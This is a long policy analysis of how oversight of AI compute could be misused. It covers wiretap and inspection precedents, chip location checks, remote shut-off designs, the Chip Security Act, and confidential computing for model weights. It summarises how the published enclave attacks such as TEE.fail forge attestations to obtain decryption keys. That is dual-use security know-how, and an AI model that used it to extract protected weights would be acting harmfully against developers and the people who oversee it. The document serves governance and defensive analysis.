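In response to Salt Typhoon, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American phone companies, ruled in January 2025 that the wiretap law itself obliged them to secure their networks. It withdrew the ruling that November. Gallagher reports that CISA commissioned a study that in June 2022 found "major structural vulnerabilities" in the country's phone networks, and that the agency kept the study from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argues that publication in 2022 would have given Congress time to prevent the intrusions. That is doubtful, since two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers used the weakness the study had identified in the phone signalling system only for some early reconnaissance, not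 to get in.

Removing a distrusted company from the network is also difficult. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* that a congressional inquiry found three Chinese state-owned carriers had kept equipment, data centre space and network connections in the United States despite federal crackdowns. One of their networks appeared in the routes to servers that Salt Typhoon used. Traffic passes through many networks, so this does not show that the carrier took part.

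### How far these cases apply to compute

The table places each case on the ladder of access from the first section.

| Case | Nearest rung for compute | Who used the access, and for what | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSCOM, 1990s | Physical inspection, with equipment left on site | US intelligence, to intercept army communications | Anonymous officials and documents; no official confirmation |
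| Chinese permit reviews | Declarations that include secrets; power to refuse service | Officials, to obtain technology for domestic companies | US findings and business surveys; China denies it |
| Athens, 2004–2005 | Control of the machines | Unknown intruders, to tap about 100 phones | Taps proven; culprit unknown |
| Salt Typhoon, disclosed 2024 | Customer identity and usage data | Hackers tied to China, who copied court-order data among much else | Official US statements; China denies it |
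| FBI system, 2026 | Pooled records held by the overseer | Unknown intruders, who exposed targets' phone numbers | Breach confirmed; link to China suspected |

An international compute regime would probably need staff on loan, as UNSCOM did. People who understand large AI clusters work mostly for a few companies in a few countries, and those countries would be the most eager to offer experts and equipment. The hidden antennas suggest that such a regime should worry about the equipment at least as much as the inspectors, because a sensor supplied and serviced by one state could sit beside another state's machines for years, while an inspector is there for only a day.

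The cases involving central stores of sensitive data apply most directly to compute oversight. A regulator that screened compute customers would in time compile a file on the companies it suspected of being fronts. Like the lists of wiretap targets, this file would exist only because of the oversight regime and would be most valuable to the people it was about, since a smuggler who read it would know which shell companies to abandon.

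Overseers have also had a stake in the industries they oversee. The US Commerce Department decides who may receive advanced chips, and it also runs a programme to promote exports of American AI. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel. Nobody has shown that officials used licensing files to help Intel or anyone else. But the United States complained of the same type of conflict of interest in China, and it would exist in any country that both regulates compute and wants national champions.

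The analogy with wiretapping does not hold for model weights, because someone needs to copy them only once. A wiretap captures only what people say while it is running, so the eavesdropper must keep it in place and risk discovery every day. If that risk were 0.5% a day, the chance of discovery over 200 days, roughly the length of the Athens operation, would be 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about four and a half hours. Even if the copying were twenty times as likely to be discovered as a day of wiretapping, the chance of discovery would be only 10%.

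The owner of a stolen model still has the original and may not notice the theft. Discovering it also comes too late to help much, because no one can recall the copy, whereas Vodafone stopped the loss by deleting the rogue software. However, a stolen model falls behind within months, while a wiretap provides new information for as long as it lasts.

When Gellman's report appeared, the State Department's spokesman, James Rubin, refused to say whether the spying had happened but argued that Iraq could not be a precedent for other arms control arrangements, because those are voluntary. Iraq had indeed accepted inspections after losing a war, so the United States risked less by abusing them than it would with a partner free to leave. A compute agreement between major powers would be voluntary, so a state caught spying would have more to lose. That should deter some misuse, but one exposed operation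 could also end the agreement faster than the exposure of spying in Iraq ended UNSCOM.

The cases are also a biased sample. People know about Athens because of a failed update, and about the antennas because officials talked to a reporter. A list of scandals leaves out regimes that kept what they learned secret, which makes misuse look more common than it is. The nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates, for example, have made many thousands of visits without a public case as well attested as UNSCOM's. The list also leaves out misuse that nobody discovered, which has the opposite effect, and there is no good way to tell which omission is larger. The cases show that governments have been willing to take the risk, but they can't supply a rate of misuse. Because misuse can go undiscovered, ten years without a known case under a compute regime would be only weak evidence that nobody had abused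 it.

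## Chip location checks and remote shut-off

Controls built into chips could let a state monitor or cut off a foreign developer without going through the compute provider. A chip that reports its location lets its maker track it years after selling it. If a chip needs permission to run, whoever grants that permission can shut it off by withholding it. Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips that cloud companies rent out, so the company and, through it, the United States would hold most of this power. Huawei's chips could give China the same power over foreign buyers, though on a smaller scale for now.

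### How a timed signal bounds distance

A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored inside the hardware and sends it back, which proves that this particular chip answered. A signed statement of this kind, about a chip's identity or the software it runs, is called an attestation. The server then measures how long the exchange took. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so

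maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

A 10-millisecond round trip between a chip and a server puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the server. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, that range includes Singapore and most of Sumatra but no part of mainland China, so a regulator can use this result to confirm that a chip sold to a Malaysian company is still outside China.

The true distance is usually much shorter than the limit, because cables don't run straight and network equipment adds delay. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the circle's radius, so a slow network can prevent an honest owner from proving where a chip is. Replies to several servers narrow the area to where their circles overlap. According to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early paper on the method, timed signals are much less precise than GPS but precise enough for export controls, and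 they are harder to falsify.

Estimates of the checks' precision vary. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate of about 20 miles at best from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, gives about 50 miles. A signal travels 20 miles (32 km) and back in about a third of a millisecond, so that precision requires nearby servers and a steady network. Even then, the check might not distinguish a data centre in Singapore from one across the strait in Malaysia.

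### What a location reveals about the user

A location check by itself reveals which chip answered, roughly where it is, and that it was switched on and connected. Someone with the replies from a whole fleet can also count the chips in an area and notice a new cluster before its owner announces it. The check gives no access to code, data or model weights.

A location check also doesn't identify who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be running regional cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The US rule on remote access addresses this through ownership checks, which a location signal can't replace.

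The products that companies already use collect more than location data. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence judges location from signal delays and server telemetry, the technical readings that machines send about themselves, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Customers also use it to monitor how their chips perform. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that location is a minor addition, since operators already record each chip's power use, which could reveal training schedules. That is true of an operator watching its own machines, but a chip maker that received the same readings would see those of many competing operators. Nvidia has also invested in both cloud companies and AI laboratories. There is no public evidence that it has used customers' readings for commercial advantage, but they would be useful in deciding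 whom to supply or invest in.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States, but not American ones, to use the Fleet Intelligence tool. A neocloud is a company whose main business is renting out AI chips. The tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, and customers can use it to prove the identity and location of their chips in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start, what would happen to companies that refused, or whether the Bureau would receive data outside audits. If it did, the US government would have routine access to data on foreign companies' chips.

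### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft required high-performance AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export.

The mechanism that the Chip Security Act would require doesn't have to be part of the chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a mechanism and let it choose among roughly four kinds. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, lists the options as facility inspections, company attestations or location signals.

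These options would give overseers very different kinds of access. An inspection lets an outsider into the building, with the dangers that the Iraqi case illustrates. If a company attests that its chips are where they should be, the government gains hardly any new access, but it has to trust the company. Signals need no visitor, but they create a lasting record of where each chip has been.

Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" audits. She argues that inspections must be random or at short notice to stop owners from moving chips beforehand. She is right about smuggling, but surprise inspections also give a provider less time to shield its customers' secrets from the inspector.

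According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the 2025 text would have companies hold the location data and notify the government only when they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Agencies would get no live feed. This is better than a government database, but American companies would hold much of the data, and the legal orders described earlier could compel them to hand it over.

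The Action Fund also claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, functions that let somebody disable a chip remotely. But the clause it quotes only bars reading the Act as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A chip maker could still install one voluntarily, and Congress could require one in another law.

In December 2026, the Act was close to passing as part of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Senator Tim Scott, whose approval was the last needed, agreed on 3 December to attach the Act and two other chip bills to the defence bill. Five days later, a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, which included new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The House could vote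 that week, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The bill would also direct the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access to AI chips, which would give the November 2026 rule a firmer basis in statute.

### How useful and costly the checks would be

CSET published the most thorough assessment, *Tracking AI Chips*, in October 2026. One of its three authors, Jacob Feldgoise, explained the findings to Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The team compared five ways to locate a chip:

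- physical inspections
- inspections by mail
- inspections by video
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, which includes GPS, estimates from network connections, and timed signals

The team assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed signals met all four criteria. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions, and physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. It still recommends inspections as a supplement, especially for following up on suspicious signals.

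The ranking on cost seems to hold, at least across the assumptions the team tried. It doesn't show how much smuggling the checks would prevent, and Feldgoise considers the size of the deterrent effect unknowable. He expects the checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. Nobody knows how much smuggling there is either. Tavenner cites one estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, but such estimates extrapolate from the schemes that investigators have found.

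The cheaper of the two methods also lets no outsider into the building, which helps prevent misuse. However, the Commerce Department might not choose it. Faisal describes the Act as allowing either location tracking or inventory monitoring, and CSET found that inventory tools fell short on security. A weak method would be the worst choice, because it would collect honest companies' data without detecting determined smugglers.

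Companies have disagreed about whether tracking is feasible. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Act and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November, Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor and former chip designer, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in private, "yeah, of course we can do this." According to Newsroom America, they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

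Foster's account alone would be weak evidence, because he wants the bill to pass. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling location software "technically feasible to develop", and two weeks after Foster's interview the company required some customers to use its own tool. It is therefore hard to dispute that location checks are feasible on newer chips. This is less certain for older chips, since Voltgrid News relays Nvidia's statement that only its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations support the attestation that Fleet Intelligence relies on.

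### Disabling a chip is a different power

A location check requires a chip to respond to a query. Remote shut-off requires it to accept an outside command or to stop working when its permission expires. The two proposals are easy to confuse because some politicians support both. Before the Act was introduced, Reuters reported that Foster wanted rules to track chips and to prevent unlicensed ones from booting up. The Act covers only tracking. Foster now plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip.

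A licence requirement would expose an owner far more than a location check would. The developer with 100,000 rented chips could lose its training run without any action by the provider or the host state, and moving to another provider wouldn't help if the new one used the same maker's chips. Whoever controlled the licences, or a hacker who stole the licensing keys, could also halt many developers at once.

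Location checks and remote shut-off aren't completely separate in practice. Whoever writes a chip's low-level software could add a shut-off in an update, even if the first version only answers location requests. The owner usually decides whether to install an update, but a rule that makes the software compulsory weakens that choice. Independent review of each version would therefore reassure foreign customers more than a promise about the first one.

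### China's accusation and Nvidia's reply

On 31 July 2025, China's cyber regulator said it had summoned Nvidia over "serious security issues" with its chips. The dispute concerned the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a press account in which the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and shut down remotely.

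The regulator published no technical evidence. It may have been referring to statements like Foster's to Reuters that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the technology needed for tracking. Having hardware that could support tracking does not prove that anyone has turned tracking on. China also had an interest in steering its companies towards domestic chips. The United States has excluded Huawei from its networks on similar suspicions, also without publishing proof of a deliberate backdoor.

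A few days later, NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* denied that the company's chips contained any of these. NVIDIA argued that a kill switch would be a permanent flaw that users couldn't control and that would help hackers, and compared it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It distinguished kill switches from optional software that the user controls, such as the feature that finds a lost phone.

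The security argument is strong, because one stolen key could disable a large part of the world's AI computing. Nvidia's examples of medical scanners, casino machines and game consoles are less convincing, since the proposals mainly concern export-controlled chips in data centres. The company also had a commercial reason to reassure Chinese buyers. Its distinction between a backdoor and a tool that customers control fits its own policy less neatly now that Fleet Intelligence will be mandatory for neoclouds outside the United States. Customers who must install the tool do not fully control it, although that does not make it a backdoor.

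Two weeks after the Chinese summons, it emerged that American authorities had secretly tracked some chips. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that they had hidden location devices in selected shipments at high risk of diversion to China. This is not a case of misuse, because the devices were meant to catch smugglers and were not built into the chips' circuits. But it makes Chinese suspicion of covert tracking easier to understand.

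### The Clipper chip

NVIDIA compared kill switches to the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls. The government kept a copy of each chip's key so that police with legal authority could listen. It split each key between two federal agencies so that neither could decrypt a call alone. Researchers found flaws, privacy groups and companies objected, few people bought devices containing the chip, and the government gave up the plan within a few years.

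The bill's supporters reject the comparison. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that location checks using timed signals need only a software update, not new hardware as Clipper did. It adds that the checks would expose no computation, while Clipper exposed the content of calls, and that companies would run them openly instead of relying on secret algorithms.

The point about content is the best of these. A stolen Clipper key would have opened private conversations, whereas stolen location records would show where chips are. The software argument also helps the other side, since software that is easy to add is easy to change. The two sides are also partly arguing about different things, because Nvidia compared Clipper to kill switches and hardware backdoors, and the Act doesn't require either. A law that prevented chips from running without a licence would be much closer to Clipper,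 since owners would need a government-approved key to use their own machines.

### The American argument against supplier influence

Foreign governments that distrust American chips can now use an argument the US government has made. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

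The ruling is disputed. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The ruling also doesn't establish that Anthropic would have interfered with a military system.

Still, a buyer in China, India or France could apply the same reasoning to a chip that an American company can switch off, and a government that accepts this reasoning for its own purchases can hardly call it paranoid. The buyer would arguably have a better case, because a shut-off function is built to interfere and the United States could order the supplier to use it. The argument is much weaker against location checks, which give the supplier information but no influence over the chip.

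### Data centres as military targets

An enemy could use location records to choose targets for missiles or drones. Amazon reported in March 2026 that, during the war with Iran, drones had directly struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. There is no public sign that the attackers used records from any compute oversight regime.

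An attacker would hardly need location checks to find a large AI data centre, which takes years to build, needs its own substations and cooling plant, and is easy to see from space. The research group Epoch AI publishes the locations of many of the largest ones, based on satellite images and permits. A timed signal can locate a chip to within 20 miles at best, which leaves an area of more than 3,000 square kilometres, far too large for aiming a weapon.

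Oversight would help an attacker more if it recorded each building's exact address and purpose. A registry might reveal, for example, that an unremarkable warehouse holds military chips. The records could also show which few sites hold most of a rival's computing, which would help an attacker disable it in a crisis. This risk is greatest for states with small or hidden facilities, because attackers already know where very large commercial sites are.

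States have accepted the risk of revealing sensitive sites to a rival before. Every January since 1992, India and Pakistan have exchanged lists giving the locations of nuclear installations they have agreed not to attack. A compute agreement could include a similar promise, although it would offer little protection in a war that one side thought it might lose.

### Requiring several parties to approve a shut-off

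If a regime includes a shut-off function, its designers can at least prevent any one party from using it alone. For example, a chip could accept a shut-off command only if three of five key holders had signed it. The holders might be governments, an international body and the chip maker. The cryptography for this is well established, but choosing the holders is difficult.

Suppose each of five key holders has a 5% chance per year of abusing its key or losing it to a thief, independently of the others. If any one holder could disable the chips alone, the chance of a wrongful shut-off would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23% a year. If three must agree, it falls to about 0.12%. But requiring more approvals also makes a justified shut-off more likely to fail. If each holder independently has a 70% chance of approving one, at least three would agree about 84% of the time, but all five would agree only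 about 17% of the time.

The key holders' independence matters more than the number of keys. If three of the five holders are close allies that act together, the chance of a wrongful shut-off returns to about 5%. Clipper had the same weakness because both agencies that held the key halves belonged to the executive branch of one government.

In *Part III*, a study of chips with a built-in security processor that enforces agreed rules, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that each bloc of states could have the ability to disable much of the others' AI compute through operating licences, to keep the balance of power stable. They don't expect the blocs to use this veto regularly, but think it would give states that had fallen behind some leverage to make the leaders slow down or share technology.

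This mutual veto lets any one bloc impose a shut-off alone, the opposite of requiring several parties to approve it. It might deter a sudden race for dominance, but it would also make coercion part of the design, and countries with no licences of their own to withhold would be the most exposed.

Aarne and Petrie also propose that rival blocs build overlapping parts of the same chip. Everything would pass through two security processors, one from each bloc, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Neither bloc could then use a backdoor in its own processor to get around the rules. They admit this would raise costs, perhaps from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost, and that both sides would still have to trust the enclosure around the processors.

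The duplicate processors protect the rules better than they protect the owner. If a mismatch locks the device, a bloc that secretly programmed its own processor to disagree could stop the other bloc's chips whenever it liked. Aarne and Petrie warn of a related danger in letting one bloc build the processor for another's chips, since deliberate flaws in the licence mechanism could restrict those chips in unexpected ways. They recommend testing a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors test one in every thousand and 1,000 devices are compromised, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and inspectors would still have to recognise the flaw.

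The designers also have to decide what happens when the key holders can't agree. If chips need regular renewals, any holder whose signature is required can shut them down by doing nothing, even under a scheme that nominally requires everyone's consent. If chips keep running unless enough holders object, holders can't shut them down through inaction, but the regime loses much of its control over smuggled chips that never receive the objection. A regime whose members fear coercion more than smuggling should let chips keep running by default.

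## Encryption that keeps the provider out

Developers can encrypt model weights in storage and on the network, but a chip needs both the weights and the user's text unencrypted to run the model. It produces each word of an answer by multiplying numbers that represent the text by billions of weights, and anyone with full control of the machine can copy these values from memory during the calculation. Homomorphic encryption would avoid this by calculating on data that stays encrypted. But it is not yet mature enough for the speed and scale of AI, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the AI developer Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs.

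Confidential computing is the practical alternative. The hardware decrypts data only inside a protected area, called an enclave, that the machine's operating system can't read. The customer no longer has to trust the provider with the data, but does have to trust several other parties.

### From encrypted file to running model

In the earlier example, the German developer that rents chips in Malaysia from an American provider encrypts the weights at home and uploads the encrypted file. It also needs a small program inside the enclave to load and run the model. Because an enclave would hide a malicious program too, Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that all parties be able to read the source code, compile it themselves and compare the results. The developer still has to trust the compilers and outside code libraries used to build the program.

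When the server starts, its main processor computes a hash of each piece of software as it loads, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the software changes. The developer has to trust the processor's maker, usually Intel or AMD, to have built it to record these fingerprints correctly. The developer may also have to trust software it can't inspect. Cohere's *Security Model*, which describes the Canadian AI company's confidential computing product, says that some of the low-level firmware is closed source. Customers can confirm that this firmware is genuine and see which version it is, but they can't check what it does.

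The processor then signs the fingerprints, and the GPU (the AI chip) adds its own signed report. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the company fuses a private signing key into each GPU during manufacture, and no software can read the key. A certificate from the chip maker confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip. Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that without the certificate, the signature would prove only that some key had signed the fingerprints. At this step, the developer trusts the chip makers not to certify a fake.

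The developer's key server compares the fingerprints with the expected ones. If they match, the server sends the decryption key in a form that only this enclave can open. This keeps the provider out only if the provider doesn't control the key server. Using the provider's own key service is easiest, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the provider could then bypass the access rules and decrypt the weights. A hacker who took over the developer's cloud account could also decrypt them by editing the rules. The developer can avoid both problems by running its own key server, but it then has to build that server well and guard it. For models that need SL4 or SL5 protection, RAND's recommendations in effect require a key that never leaves an enclave.

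The enclave can now decrypt the weights and pass them to the GPU over an encrypted link. Hardware firewalls around part of the GPU's memory keep out the host operating system and cloud administrators, as Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips control access to their memory but don't encrypt its contents, because decrypting the weights at every access would slow the chip too much. The developer therefore relies on Nvidia's hardware and firmware to enforce the access rules.

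Finally, the enclave encrypts the answer and sends it to the user. The developer has to trust its own program not to leak the weights along with the answers. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists threats the arrangement doesn't protect against, including vulnerable or malicious software inside the enclave, a compromised key administrator, physical attacks, and side channels (leaks through clues such as timing).

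### Support and speed on current chips

Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU to support confidential computing, according to Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025). In the Blackwell generation, the protected area can span up to eight GPUs. VentureBeat reported that the Vera Rubin NVL72, which Nvidia announced in 2026, extends it to a whole rack of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them.

Eight GPUs are enough to run many large models. Each of Nvidia's B200 chips has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so eight have about 1.46 terabytes. The two-terabyte model in the earlier example would fit if it were compressed from two bytes per parameter to one, as developers often do.

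Training a frontier model is much harder to protect. A run on 100,000 chips would fill about 1,400 of the new racks, and the encryption inside a rack doesn't cover the network between racks. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) describe protecting traffic between servers as structurally harder, and they did not measure it.

The slowdown was measured on a single server with eight B200s by running each job with and without protection. Well-tuned software served models 1–3% more slowly with protection on. Standard software without Nvidia's fixes lost 34–39% of its speed on one GPU, mainly because the chip sat idle while it waited for encrypted copies. Training speed on eight GPUs fell by 10–13%, entirely because the traffic between them was encrypted. If the same loss held for the $430 million run in the earlier example, protection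 would add roughly $50–65 million to the bill.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and Nvidia sells the chips, so all of them have reasons to report small performance losses. Nvidia advertises "up to" 98% of normal performance, but its results for one large model show losses of 1.0–7.5%, depending on the load. In the academic study *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025) found losses of 4–8% on the H100, which shrank with larger batches and longer inputs. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that the larger of two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests when protection was on. Speed is therefore no longer a good reason to refuse protection when serving models, provided that somebody tunes the software.

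### Who uses it

Companies have so far used enclaves more to protect users' prompts than to protect model weights. Apple, WhatsApp and Google run AI services in enclaves to show that they don't see users' data, according to Gloria Z. Cohere sells a service, Model Vault Encrypted, in which the user's device encrypts each prompt and only the enclave can decrypt it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out enclaves.

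There is less evidence that leading developers protect their weights this way. *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, Anthropic's announcement accompanying the 2025 white paper, described the work as early research. Some chips that developers use did not fully support confidential computing, so Anthropic planned to put a small trusted program on a separate virtual machine. Meanwhile, it would rely on its compute providers to secure the building and the hypervisor, the software that divides a server among customers. That design would limit what a hacker could do inside Anthropic's own systems, but it wouldn't keep the provider out.

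Anthropic may have gone further since then. The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* estimates about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch enclave-based services for users by mid-2027.

### What a government order would still reach

Heim and colleagues suggest that confidential computing could prevent governments from compelling providers to hand over sensitive data. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* makes a similar claim about subpoenas for users' prompts.

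If the customer holds the keys, encryption protects against an ordinary order for stored data, because the provider can hand over only an encrypted file. The government could keep the file in case someone later breaks the encryption. A model would probably be obsolete by then, but old prompts might still be worth reading, so they are at greater risk.

The host state would also gain little by openly seizing the servers. If Malaysian police switched them off and carried them away, the machines would need the key again to restart, and the developer in Germany could refuse to send it. This works only if the key server is outside Malaysia. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key server offline except when an enclave needs a key.

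Confidential computing does not stop a state from ordering a developer within its reach to hand over the weights. A state could also demand that a provider weaken or withdraw the protection in future, as Britain did with Apple's encrypted backups. And it could ask a provider to help break into the enclave, which became much more realistic in 2025.

### The attacks of 2025

Three attacks published that year target the main processors these enclaves rely on. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap and TEE.fail, and researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. All three require physical access to the server, because the attacker must attach a small device to its memory.

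| Attack | Protection that researchers broke | Server memory | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon processors | DDR4 (older) | $1,000 or less |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | DDR4 (older) | Under €50 |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX on Xeon processors; AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 | DDR5 (current) | Under $1,000 |

SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP are the makers' names for their enclave technologies. Intel's notice about the attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as the platforms concerned. In their paper, also titled *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) say a hobbyist could build their equipment from second-hand parts, while an earlier study had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

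TEE.fail matters most for AI. Chuang and colleagues extracted the secret key that an Intel processor uses to prove its identity, from a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. The key let them sign false attestations. They then ran an AI application with no protection and still passed Nvidia's attestation check, without breaking the GPU, by using a genuine report from a GPU in another computer. This shows that the GPU's signature can become useless if the processor's fails, so the two are not independent safeguards.

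A false attestation would defeat the key release described above, because the developer's server would receive the expected fingerprints and send the key to a machine the attacker can read. A cluster of 100,000 chips, with eight in each server, has 12,500 servers. Unless the developer ties its keys to particular processors, an attacker might need to compromise only one server.

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, notes that TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system. This requirement would stop a technician who has only simple tools and brief physical access, but not a provider, which already controls the operating system on its own machines.

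No one is publicly known to have used these attacks on a cloud customer. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since KU Leuven says Battering RAM leaves no trace. The university says the necessary access could come through data-centre maintenance staff or large-scale government surveillance.

Some attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that researchers extracted a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors using software alone. Milan is an older generation, but providers keep servers for years.

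### How the vendors replied

Intel and AMD said they do not promise that their products will prevent physical attacks. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigation. Intel (2025) said in its reply to WireTap and Battering RAM that it would not issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. It pointed to an optional mode on its newer processors that adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but it lists those processors among the ones affected by TEE.fail.

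The flaws in memory encryption are unlikely to be fixed soon. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update can't fix them in existing processors, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for robust hardware fixes is not realistic as of 2026.

The vendors had stated this limit before the attacks. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) says the threat models for confidential computing have always excluded physical attacks, and Intel cites its own 2021 paper. Schneier objects that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves are supposed to address. That is how people often describe the technology, and a customer who hears that the provider can't see its data will naturally assume this includes the provider's technicians.

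The exclusion is crucial for compute oversight because the provider has physical access to every server, and the host state can send people into the building. Chuang and colleagues write, "Users of TEEs must ensure they trust their cloud." TEE stands for trusted execution environment, another name for an enclave.

Most proposed remedies still depend on that trust. Intel advises customers to understand how well their platforms are physically protected. Some services now release secrets only to processors they know to be in secure buildings. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations vouch for machines in their care. Such checks are useful because Nvidia's attestation doesn't show where a machine is, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes. They would stop a criminal with a compromised server in a garage, but not a provider that abuses a server in its own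 secure building, or a government that orders it to.

According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's recommendations for SL4 and SL5 require enclaves that protect against physical attacks. Ordinary server processors don't provide this protection on their own, so a developer would also need sealed or closely guarded hardware.

Enclaves still make misuse much harder, because someone has to tamper with a server in secret, and several colleagues may notice. Without enclaves, an engineer can copy a customer's data with routine tools, and a legal department can have it ready in days. In the earlier formula for when misuse is worthwhile, enclaves raise C, the cost, and probably q, the chance of discovery.

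Heim and colleagues' claim is therefore too strong, although confidential computing would stop many orders in practice. A court might readily order a company to retrieve a file but hesitate to make its staff break into a customer's protected machine. Intelligence law is less predictable. Since 2024, Section 702 has covered companies with access to the equipment, which these attacks require. It is not publicly known whether the duty to assist extends to fitting a device.

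### Trust in the chip maker

Schneier explains that enclaves separate the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it. A cloud provider that wants to cheat then needs a flaw in another company's product. Much of the benefit disappears if the same state can give orders to both companies.

Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies, so a US agency that wanted the German developer's weights could, in principle, ask one of them to certify a false identity, sign firmware containing a hidden flaw, or keep quiet about a flaw it had found. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list planted flaws and stolen signing keys among the risks of confidential computing. They are writing about hackers, but the customer's loss would be the same if a chip maker planted the flaw or misused its keys under government orders.

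No public evidence shows that any of the three companies has done this, and a company that was caught would lose customers around the world. A false certificate would also be useless without a machine that could pose as the developer's server, so the agency would usually need the provider's help too. But in this example the provider is American as well. Confidential computing would protect the German developer better against Malaysia, which can enter the building but can't give orders to the chip makers in the United States. A developer that rented Huawei chips from Alibaba would have the same problem with China, because both companies are Chinese.

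Sometimes the compute provider also designs the hardware meant to keep it out. Amazon designs the Nitro system that isolates its customers' enclaves, and Google designs the TPU chips behind its Private AI Compute service. An outside security firm, NCC Group, reviewed Amazon's claim that its staff can't reach customers' data on Nitro. Such a review is useful evidence about the design, but it can't rule out a later secret order to provide access.

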